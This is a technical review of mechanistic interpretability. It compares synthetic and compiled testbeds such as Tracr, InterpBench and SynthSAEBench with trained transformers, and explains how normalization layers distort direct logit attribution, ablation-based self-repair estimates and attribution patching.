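# Structure in trained transformers that toy and compiled interpretability testbeds leave out

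## What testbed networks contain and what they leave out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine a network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input) to try to work out which quantities the network represents and what it does with them. Most of this work is on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The results are hard to check because nobody wrote the algorithm that a trained language model runs, so there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with.

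Researchers test interpretability methods on testbeds, which are networks or synthetic data sources whose true features or circuit they already know. A feature is a quantity that a model represents, such as whether the current word is a name, and a circuit is the set of components that together carry out some task. Some testbeds are vectors that a short program makes by adding up vectors from a fixed list. Others are small transformers whose weights are either written by a compiler or trained to implement a prescribed algorithm. All of them are simpler than a language model, which also has layers that rescale its activations, single values thousands of times larger than the typical one, tokens that draw attention regardless of their meaning, traces of word position, and signals that stay active through most of a text.

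### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns every token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a position. It computes something and adds the result to what is already there, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, liken it to a memory through which early layers hand results on to late ones. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final residual vector by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

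$$\operatorname{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. It contains one or more heads, and every head multiplies the residual vectors by learned matrices to obtain, for each position $i$, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

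$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The head averages the values $v_j$ with these weights, maps the average back to $d$ dimensions with one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. Language models mask out later positions, so that a token can draw only on itself and on what came before it. Softmax weights are all positive and sum to one, which means that a head has no way of attending to nothing.

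The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. ReLU, the simplest common choice for $\sigma$, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Trained language models usually also have a normalization layer in front of each block and another before the output matrix. The two common kinds are

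$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2+\varepsilon}} + b$$

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $d$ entries of $x$, the gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors with one number per dimension, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying $x$ by ten leaves both outputs practically unchanged. Each block therefore receives an input that depends on the direction of the residual vector and barely on its length.

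### Probes, attribution and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations. To detect past tense, for example, logistic regression takes residual vectors $x$ from one layer, each labeled by whether its sentence is in the past tense, and finds a direction $w$ and an offset $c$ such that $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+c)})$ is close to one for past-tense sentences and close to zero for others. Researchers use the probe's accuracy as a proxy for the extent to which the model represents tense at that layer. Lindner and colleagues caution that such results are hard to interpret correctly, and give this as a reason to test probes on models whose representations people fully understand.

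Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among the model's parts. Direct logit attribution relies on the final residual vector being the sum of everything the components wrote. If the last normalization layer divided by a constant, each component's contribution to a logit would be its own output, rescaled and multiplied by the output matrix. Attribution patching estimates how some output measure $m$ would change if an activation $a$ took the value $a'$ that it has on another input. The estimate is $(a'-a)\cdot \partial m/\partial a$. One backward pass supplies the gradient for every activation, while the exact answer would need a separate run for each. Researchers who use either method commonly hold the normalization scale fixed, which *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes as an imperfect approximation.

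Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They rest on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. A model can hold more features than it has dimensions if the directions are only nearly at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. An SAE tries to recover those directions. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, it encodes an activation $a$ as a vector $f$, typically much longer than $a$, and decodes it again:

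$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $f$ are the SAE's latents, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes. Training minimizes $\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda\mathcal{S} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$. The second term penalizes having many active latents, and the third, which some designs omit, discourages dead latents, which never activate. Other SAEs drop the second term and use a $\sigma$ that keeps only the largest entries. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature of the model, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. Because the first term is a squared error, the loss falls most when the SAE reproduces whatever is largest in $a$, whether or not it is interesting.

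### Building the testbeds

The simplest testbeds contain no transformer, only vectors that imitate activations under the linear representation hypothesis. The experimenter fixes $N$ unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_N$, one per feature, in a space of fewer than $N$ dimensions. In each sample, every feature fires independently with a small probability. The experimenter draws a size $c_i$ for each feature that fires and adds up $\sum_i c_i d_i$. Since few features fire at once, they seldom interfere even though their directions overlap. A classic example, from a 2022 study of toy models by Elhage and colleagues, packs five features into two dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that such experiments often use fewer than ten independent features, and that later SAE papers have tended to build their own variants, which makes the results hard to compare.

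Their benchmark is an attempt to scale up and standardize the recipe. The standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To make a sample, the generator first draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one for each feature. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds a threshold set so that this happens with probability $p_i$. Each firing feature then receives a size from a normal distribution cut off at zero, with a mean between 4 and 5. The generator next applies a hierarchy of 128 trees, covering 10,880 of the features, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings are mutually exclusive, and a child's size grows with its parent's. Finally, the generator adds up the active directions and a constant bias vector of length 0.5.

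Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose several of these numbers to resemble language models. The activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, to match layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open model. Firing probabilities follow a power law, from 0.4 for the most frequent feature down to 0.0005, and about 34 features are active in an average sample. The typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would be equally crowded in Gemma-2-2b, a language model whose residual stream is roughly three times as wide. They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on the data, reasoning that SAEs for real models also have fewer latents than there are features.

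The generator draws each sample separately rather than as part of a sequence, so a sample has no position or neighbours. No attention or normalization layer acts on it either. These simplifications may be reasonable for testing dictionary learning, but they rule out testing any method that needs a computation to explain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that the hyperparameters are partly guesswork, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate.

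Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to supply the missing computation. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, into the weights of a transformer that runs them. It traces the program into a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into a block of weights. Elementwise operations become feed-forward blocks, and operations that select some positions and average a quantity over them become attention heads. Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers.

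The running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 named dimensions. Twelve hold the input: a one-hot code for the token (a 1 in the coordinate for that token, zeros in the others), a one-hot code for the position, and a constant coordinate called `one` that equals 1 everywhere. A feed-forward block writes whether the token is "x" into the thirteenth dimension, and an attention head averages that value over the positions so far and writes the answer into the fourteenth. Each variable keeps its own dimensions, at right angles to those of every other variable, from the first layer to the last.

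Lindner and colleagues removed LayerNorm from the transformer implementation that Tracr targets, so nothing rescales these labelled coordinates between blocks.

A RASP program may select no positions at all, which softmax does not permit. Tracr handles this with a mandatory beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that acts as the default target. It gives selected tokens a score of 1 and unselected tokens a score of 0, uses the constant coordinate `one` to add 1/2 to the score of BOS from every query, and then multiplies all scores by 100. If the program selects a token, that token scores 100 against 50 for BOS, and BOS receives a share of about $e^{-50}$. If the program selects nothing, BOS scores 50 against 0 and receives almost all of the attention. Lindner and colleagues adopted the device for practical reasons and remark that real models sometimes behave similarly.

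A compiled model is easy to read partly because its variables line up with its coordinates, and an interpretability method could exploit this alignment. One remedy, which Lindner and colleagues tried, is to use a learned projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Their counting model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, because it had switched from a one-hot code for each token's target position to a single number. The compressed model was more realistic, but its annotations were no longer exactly true. For a testbed, that loss outweighs the added realism, because a testbed's value lies in its annotations.

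RASP is an awkward language, and for a time a shortage of programs limited what people could do with Tracr. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs and their compiled weights in *TracrBench*. A language model of the time wrote 49 of them correctly, and they wrote the rest by hand. Each program had to run, match a Python reference on 1,000 random inputs, pass Tracr's validator, and compile to a transformer that agreed with the program on the same inputs. Most programs are short, with 3 to 10 RASP function calls, though the largest compiled transformers reach 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer point out that the compiled weights still differ from those of trained transformers in how many are zero and in the rank of the matrices.

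*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same kind of program but sets the weights by gradient descent. It contains 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one is a simplified version of a circuit researchers had found in GPT-2. That circuit performs indirect object identification, which means finishing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

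The training relies on interchange interventions. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves the output of some component, and then inserts that output while running the network on a second input. Evan Anders, in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks*, gives the example of an algorithm that adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c. On the inputs 2, 3, 4 it returns 9. If the intermediate sum comes from a run on 5, 1, 7, it is 6 instead of 5, and the algorithm returns 10. A transformer that implements this algorithm in known places must also return 10 when the experimenter makes the same swap in the component assigned to a + b.

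Ordinary interchange intervention training trains the network to match the algorithm under such swaps. Gupta and colleagues found that components with no assigned role could still contribute to the answer. Their strict version adds a penalty whenever a swap in one of these unassigned components changes the answer, along with a standard loss for wrong answers. They trained each of the 16 main algorithmic models until it passed every such check on the validation data. Anders suspected that two unassigned components could still compensate for each other, because the training intervened on only one at a time. He proposed intervening on a random half of them together, and Gupta and colleagues trained the 69 models they added later this way.

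The resulting weights look much more natural. On the task of counting "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weights using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence from an ordinarily trained transformer was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. The networks are still tiny, though, and each performs a single task. Several configurations in *Add new models*, an upload by iarcuschin to the benchmark's public repository, have a residual stream of four dimensions and 384 weights in their attention and feed-forward blocks. In the model card for *InterpBench*, Gupta and colleagues also warn that the training fixes which attention heads belong to the circuit but not whether a head acts through its queries, keys or values, so results from a method that reports at that finer level must be rounded up to whole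 heads.

### Nuisance structure and the gaps

Nuisance structure is regular structure in a model's activations that a method is not meant to detect but that affects its results. All the structures covered in later sections are nuisances in some context, depending on the method's purpose. For example, word position is a nuisance when training a probe for past tense, but it is the object of study in research on how a model counts.

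The label also doesn't mean that the model could do without the structure, as the BOS token in Tracr shows. Attention to BOS usually carries no content and only means that the program selected nothing. Without the token, though, softmax would spread the head's attention evenly over all positions, and the head would write an unwanted average into the residual stream. In Tracr's operation for counting how many positions a program selected, attention to BOS does carry the signal. The compiler always includes BOS in that head's attention, so with $w$ selected tokens BOS receives a share of $1/(1+w)$, and the next feed-forward block recovers $w$ from that share.

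The table shows whether each testbed contains each structure. Only InterpBench has entries marked "Not measured". Its weights were set by gradient descent, so it could contain structures that nobody intended. Gupta and colleagues compared its weights and circuit behaviour with those of ordinary models but did not report a search for extreme activations or attention sinks.

| Structure | Toy superposition data | Tracr and TracrBench | InterpBench | SynthSAEBench-16k |
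|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization layers | absent | absent | partly present | absent |
| Massive activations (huge, nearly constant values at single tokens) | absent | absent | not measured | absent |
| Outlier dimensions (large values across many tokens) | absent | absent | not measured | absent |
| Off-centre activations (a mean away from zero) | partly present | partly present | partly present | partly present |
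| Attention sinks (tokens that draw attention whatever they mean) | absent | partly present | not measured | absent |
| Position signals | absent | present | present | absent |
| Features active on many tokens | absent | partly present | partly present | partly present |

The InterpBench paper does not state which kind of normalization its models use, so the entry here comes from the model configurations. In iarcuschin's upload, the normalization field is empty for nine algorithmic models, including those that count prime factors and swap neighbouring elements. The model trained to identify indirect objects through next-token prediction uses a variant of LayerNorm without its own gain and bias. Beyond this one language task, the collection therefore offers little for testing how a method handles normalization.

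Both families of small transformers contain position signals because a network cannot reverse a sequence or increment the elements at odd positions without them. In Tracr, these signals occupy their own coordinates and can affect other coordinates only if the program calls for it. Tracr has no massive activations or outlier dimensions because most activations are zero and the constant coordinate is no larger than any other 1 in the residual stream. SynthSAEBench-16k excludes both by using random directions and moderate sizes. Its samples have lengths of 28 give or take 5, so none is much longer than the rest.

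Off-centre activations are the only structure that every testbed has to some degree. In the input to a Tracr model with four equally likely tokens and four positions, leaving BOS aside, the constant coordinate has a mean of 1 and no variation, and each one-hot coordinate has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. The squared mean vector and the summed variances both come to 1.5, so the mean is exactly as long as the vector of standard deviations. This offset is large but harmless to anyone who can read the coordinate labels. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the deliberate bias of 0.5 is under 2% of the typical activation length. The features move the mean further because their sizes are never negative. The most frequent feature fires on 40% of samples with an average size near 5, which shifts the mean by about 2 along that feature's direction. Toy data with non-negative feature sizes is also off-centre,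 but on a smaller scale.

InterpBench acquired its constant offsets by accident. The strict training swaps a spare component's output on one input for its output on another, so it does not penalize a component that produces the same vector every time. Gupta and colleagues saw the effect when they replaced outputs with zeros. In the model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median spare component changed 75% of the answers, whereas replacing its output with its own average changed practically none. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, and note that researchers widely regard replacement with zeros as unreliable. Both explanations are consistent with a network that has come to depend on a constant outside its official circuit.

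The testbeds contain some features that are active on many tokens, but for different reasons. Tracr's constant coordinate is active on every token, and in the counting task used in both Tracr and InterpBench, the running fraction is non-zero from the first "x" onwards. SynthSAEBench-16k includes frequent features by design. Its firing probabilities start at a maximum of 40% and fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a feature's rank, so only about 15 of its 16,384 features fire on more than 10% of samples.

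## Normalization layers and errors in attribution

Direct logit attribution is inexact because the last normalization layer, like every other, divides by the size of the whole residual vector instead of by a constant. Each component's contribution therefore depends on all the others. If one attention head writes a longer vector, the divisor usually grows and every other component's contribution shrinks, even if the head writes in a direction that no other component uses.

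The division is the only part of the layer that causes this trouble. Write $s(x)$ for the divisor, which is the standard deviation of the entries of $x$ in LayerNorm and their root mean square in RMSNorm. A LayerNorm followed by a weight matrix $W$ computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\,W = \frac{x\,P\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W}{s(x)} + bW$$

Here $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean, and $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ has the gains on its diagonal. After training, $P$, $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ and $W$ are fixed, so a researcher can multiply them and use the product as the new weight matrix. The vector $bW$ is also constant and can be added to the next block's bias. Researchers call this folding, and it leaves the model's output unchanged. The divisor $s(x)$ can't be folded into a fixed matrix because its value changes from token to token. GPT-2 Small performs this division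 25 times, twice in each of its 12 layers and once at the end.

### Direct effect and direct logit attribution

Let $r$ be the final residual vector, $c$ the part of it that one component wrote, $N$ the last normalization layer and $W_U$ the output matrix. The component's direct effect is the change in the logits that results from taking $c$ out of $r$ and leaving everything else in place:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = N(r)\,W_U - N(r-c)\,W_U$$

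Direct logit attribution keeps the divisor from the original run:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{c\,P\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_U}{s(r)}$$

A two-dimensional example shows how much direct logit attribution can differ from a component's direct effect. Suppose the residual vector is (3, 4), where one component wrote (0, 4) and the rest of the model wrote (3, 0). The last layer is an RMSNorm without gains, and each coordinate of its output is one logit. The root mean square of (3, 4) is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$, so the logits are (0.849, 1.131). Direct logit attribution divides (0, 4) by the same 3.54 and credits the component with (0, 1.13), which means no effect on the first logit. Without the component, the residual vector is (3, 0), its root mean square falls to 2.12, and the logits are (1.414, 0). The direct effect is the difference, about (−0.57, 1.13), so the component lowers the first logit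 even though it writes nothing to the first coordinate.

The general relation is simple. Let $\ell$ be the original value of some logit, leaving constant terms aside, and let $S = s(r)$ and $S' = s(r-c)$ be the divisors with and without the component. Then

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\mathrm{DLA} - \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell$$

In the example, $S/S'$ is 5/3, and the second term alone gives −0.57. That term depends on the whole logit, so a small change in the divisor can outweigh the component's own contribution. For a logit of 15 and a component one tenth as long as the residual vector, the size of the second term depends on the component's direction. If the component is at right angles to the rest of the vector, removing it shrinks the divisor by about 0.5%, and the second term is less than 0.1. If its cosine similarity with the residual vector is 0.5, $S/S'$ is about 1.05 and the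 second term is about 0.7.

An advantage of direct logit attribution is that its results add up. The contributions of (0, 4) and (3, 0) sum to exactly the logits the model produced, whereas their direct effects, (−0.57, 1.13) and (0.85, −0.28), sum to (0.28, 0.85), which does not match those logits. Direct logit attribution therefore correctly divides up an output the model has already produced. However, researchers often read it as a prediction of what would happen without a component, and it is wrong for that purpose.

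"Direct effect" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) use it for the effect with the divisor held fixed, while *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* uses it for the effect with the divisor recomputed, as in the formula above.

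In a transformer without normalization, both divisors equal 1, so the two quantities are the same. Direct logit attribution would therefore score perfectly against direct effects on any Tracr model, no matter how badly it scored on GPT-2.

### Removing normalization from GPT-2

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) measures the error in GPT-2 by comparing the model with versions of it that have no normalization. These versions replace the divisor $s(x)$ with a fixed number, the average standard deviation over all tokens in a training batch. The rest of the layer is linear and can be folded into the adjacent weights.

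Removing every normalization at once ruins the model beyond repair. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and removed one normalization at a time, with a few training steps after each removal for the loss to recover. In GPT-2 Small, they started at step 20 with the normalizations on the inputs to the MLPs, then removed those for queries and keys, then those for values, and finally the last normalization in the model at step 104 of 300. They also penalized positions whose standard deviation strayed from the average, because large differences in vector length between positions made training unstable. They excluded the first token and any end-of-text tokens from that average because their standard deviations in GPT-2 are far larger than those of other tokens. An earlier procedure without the penalty worked on GPT-2 Small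 but failed on larger models.

The table gives the average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The control models had the same number of fine-tuning steps but kept normalization. The Pile is a large, varied text collection, and its filtered version omits sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | LN-free | Filtered Pile: original | Control | LN-free |
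|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the LN-free models beat the originals, but only because they had extra training on that dataset, and the controls did better still. On the filtered Pile, the LN-free models are worse than the originals by 0.03 to 0.10. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the controls, so normalization seems to give a small benefit that these models can't recover in another way. The procedure itself takes 1.5 GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, though finding settings that worked for the larger models took considerably more.

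On the unfiltered Pile, the LN-free GPT-2 XL has a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median loss hardly changed (1.09 against 1.01), and the whole difference in the mean comes from three of the 10,000 samples, in which the loss on single tokens runs into the millions. These losses start at combinations of tabs, form feeds and line breaks that were missing from the fine-tuning data. A likely reason is that the division in the final LN used to keep the logits within bounds by giving every vector about the same length. Without it, an unusual input that produces a very long residual vector also produces very large logits.

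For the 2026 conference version, Baroni and colleagues changed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and claimed only that these models can perform comparably without normalization. In their slides, they say it is an open question whether the removal works for models beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

### How large the attribution error is

Baroni and colleagues computed the direct logit attribution and direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They then divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average absolute direct effect. The result was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the fine-tuned control, and 0% in the LN-free model.

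The zero follows from algebra, since nothing nonlinear remains between the final residual vector and the logits, so only the 49% is an empirical finding. Because it is a ratio of two averages, some heads' scores may be nearly right and others useless. It also applies to individual logits, which change whenever the divisor changes, even if they all move together. A researcher comparing two candidate answers would see less error, because the difference between their logits replaces $\ell$ in the formula above and is usually much smaller than either logit.

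Researchers could avoid the problem by studying the LN-free models instead, but their exact attributions would describe a different network. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in using these models as stand-ins for the originals. Fine-tuning changed the weights, and without LN the first token no longer has an exceptionally long residual vector. The LN-free models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability over the vocabulary, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The changes were much smaller in GPT-2 XL, where entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381 and calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.025.

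### Self-repair through the divisor

A changing divisor also distorts experiments that remove components from a running model. To judge how much a component matters, researchers often ablate it by replacing its output with zeros, its average, or its output on unrelated text (resampling). The model's output frequently changes by less than the component's own contribution because the rest of the network compensates for part of what was removed, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a substantial part of self-repair comes from the final normalization, though they had expected later attention heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it.

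Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5, and that ablating the head reduces the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, with $S/S' = 1.02$. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. This is a drop of only 0.21, which makes the head look less than half as important as it was. The other contributions grew because removing the head shortened the vector and so reduced the divisor, even though no other component changed its output.

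The vector usually does become shorter. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is because when a head strongly raises the correct token's logit, other components are likely to raise it too, so the head's output points partly along the residual vector. For one head in Pythia-160M, they examined the 2% of a million tokens to which the head contributed most. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

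The effect of normalization is especially easy to isolate for another head in the last layer of the same model. Pythia runs the attention and MLP blocks of a layer in parallel, so no other attention head or MLP receives this head's output, and only the normalization can compensate for its loss. Replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even on tokens where the head had contributed positively to that logit.

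Across models, normalization compensated for an average of about 30% of an ablated head's contribution in many layers. Rushing and Nanda warn against taking this number too literally, because self-repair varies widely from token to token and they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. They regard the effect as a by-product of ablation, which puts the network into states that ordinary text might never produce. They advise either not replacing outputs with zeros or holding the divisor fixed during the ablation. They note that RMSNorm produces the same effect.

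### Confidence neurons

In self-repair, the divisor changes as a side effect of the experiment, but some neurons in language models change it as their main function. Stolfo and colleagues studied a handful of neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small whose output weights were unusually large but had hardly any effect on the logits when multiplied by the output matrix. This was puzzling because training normally shrinks weights that do nothing, so large weights suggest that a neuron is useful. Other researchers had named these entropy neurons, and they are also called confidence neurons.

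Confidence neurons write into directions that the output matrix maps to almost nothing. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 Small's output matrix to measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream. The response is nearly zero for the weakest dozen or so. A confidence neuron's output lies almost entirely in this subspace, so direct logit attribution gives it a score close to zero. But the output still makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

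Shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves their order unchanged but brings the probabilities closer together, so the model predicts the same token with less confidence. If there are only two tokens and their logits differ by 2, softmax gives the token with the higher logit a probability of 88%. If the normalization layer's divisor doubles, the difference falls to 1 and the probability to 73%.

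To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues tested six confidence neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. They set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons but a large one for the confidence neurons, in some cases removing all but a small fraction of the effect. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Since LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, the mechanism does not depend on subtracting the mean.

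One of these neurons is especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each twice in a row, and kept the neuron's activation during the second copy from rising above its average in the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron appears to work as a hedge. It makes the model slightly worse on tokens it would have predicted correctly, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong.

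The LN-free models offer an independent check, because confidence neurons should have no effect without LayerNorm to act through. Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three confidence neurons in the original, control and LN-free versions of GPT-2 Medium. In all three versions, these neurons had large weights and wrote into directions that the output matrix filters out. Fixing all three neurons at their averages in the original model reduced entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the LN-free model, it changed neither. In the original GPT-2 XL, however, the same intervention moved confidence in the opposite direction.

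Losing these neurons seems to explain only part of the LN-free models' overconfidence. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched the LN-free model's, but its loss still differed by about 0.06.

### Attribution patching and the missing improvement

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of the network. To find out how an activation in an earlier layer affects the output, researchers use activation patching, which swaps a single activation between runs, as in an interchange intervention. The two runs usually use prompts that differ in one detail, such as which name a sentence repeats. Attribution patching replaces the separate run for each swap with the gradient estimate given earlier, which treats the network as linear around the original run. Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching* that this would make testing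 every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster.

Nanda found the estimates good for small activations, such as the output of a single head, and bad for whole residual vectors. He singled out normalization as a "particularly thorny non-linearity" and gave a geometric reason. For an RMSNorm without gains, and ignoring $\varepsilon$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial N(x)}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{s(x)}\left(I - \frac{x^{\top}x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)$$

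with $x$ as a row vector. The matrix in brackets deletes whatever part of a change lies along $x$ and keeps the part at right angles to it. That is right for tiny changes, since making a vector slightly longer doesn't alter its normalized version. For large changes it can be badly wrong. In the earlier example with (3, 4), the gradient estimate for the effect of the component (0, 4) is (−0.54, 0.41), while the true effect is (−0.57, 1.13). Freezing the divisor gives (0, 1.13). Each approximation gets a different coordinate right.

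Nanda guessed that the problem matters little for small patches, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. It matters more for patches that replace an entire residual vector, because much of the change can lie along the vector itself. He had expected such patches to work almost perfectly near the end of the network, where little computation is left, and concluded that normalization made them fail.

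If so, removing normalization should have clearly improved the estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect-object prompts, like the earlier sentence about Mary and John. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching does worst, in GPT-2 Small, the LN-free version and the control. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's, so a positive number would mean an improvement. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing normalization did not improve the estimates.

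Baroni and colleagues, who had expected the opposite, infer that the errors come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the network. Candidates include attention's softmax, whose gradient can nearly vanish where it is saturated, and the MLPs' activation functions, which have flat regions. The result is evidence against the view that normalization is the main obstacle, but it comes from one small model and one task, and the LN-free model had to adapt to the change. If fine-tuning made other parts of the network do more of the nonlinear computation, their errors could have grown as the normalization error disappeared. The experiment also measured patches to whole residual vectors, so it provides little information about patches to individual heads, for which the estimates were already good.

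### Freezing the divisor on purpose

Many attribution methods record the divisor $s(x)$ during the forward pass and then treat it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. This makes the layer linear without changing the model's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass an output score backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs, follows this rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces the rule to a 2022 proposal by Ali and colleagues. The practice has also spread beyond language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in an image-generating diffusion model with each divisor frozen at its recorded value, and keeps the subtraction of the mean because that step is already linear.

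*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that freezing the normalization divisor corrects a bias in ordinary gradients. An ordinary gradient includes the compensation from the divisor, so it underestimates the importance of components, as ablation does when there is self-repair. The paper's method, GIM, freezes the divisor and adjusts the gradient through softmax. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, since the gradient would otherwise count that input twice.

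The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures how well the circuits a method finds reproduce the full model's behaviour. GIM scored 2.13 on this benchmark, averaged over tasks and four language models, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on every task. On a second score, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts the answer, GIM did about as well as earlier methods.

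To see what freezing itself contributes, Edin and colleagues switched it off and left the other changes in place. They ran this comparison on a related task, scoring the importance of input tokens, because it needs less computation. Freezing usually helped, but not for every model or on every measure. One measure is how much the model's answer worsens when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted. On a set of yes/no questions, removing freezing lowered this score from 0.69 to 0.36 for the smallest LLaMA model and from 0.59 to 0.37 for Gemma-2 2B. For Qwen-2.5 3B, removing freezing raised the score on five of the six datasets and left it unchanged on the sixth. On a complementary measure, which keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, Qwen-2.5 3B did better with freezing on five of the six.

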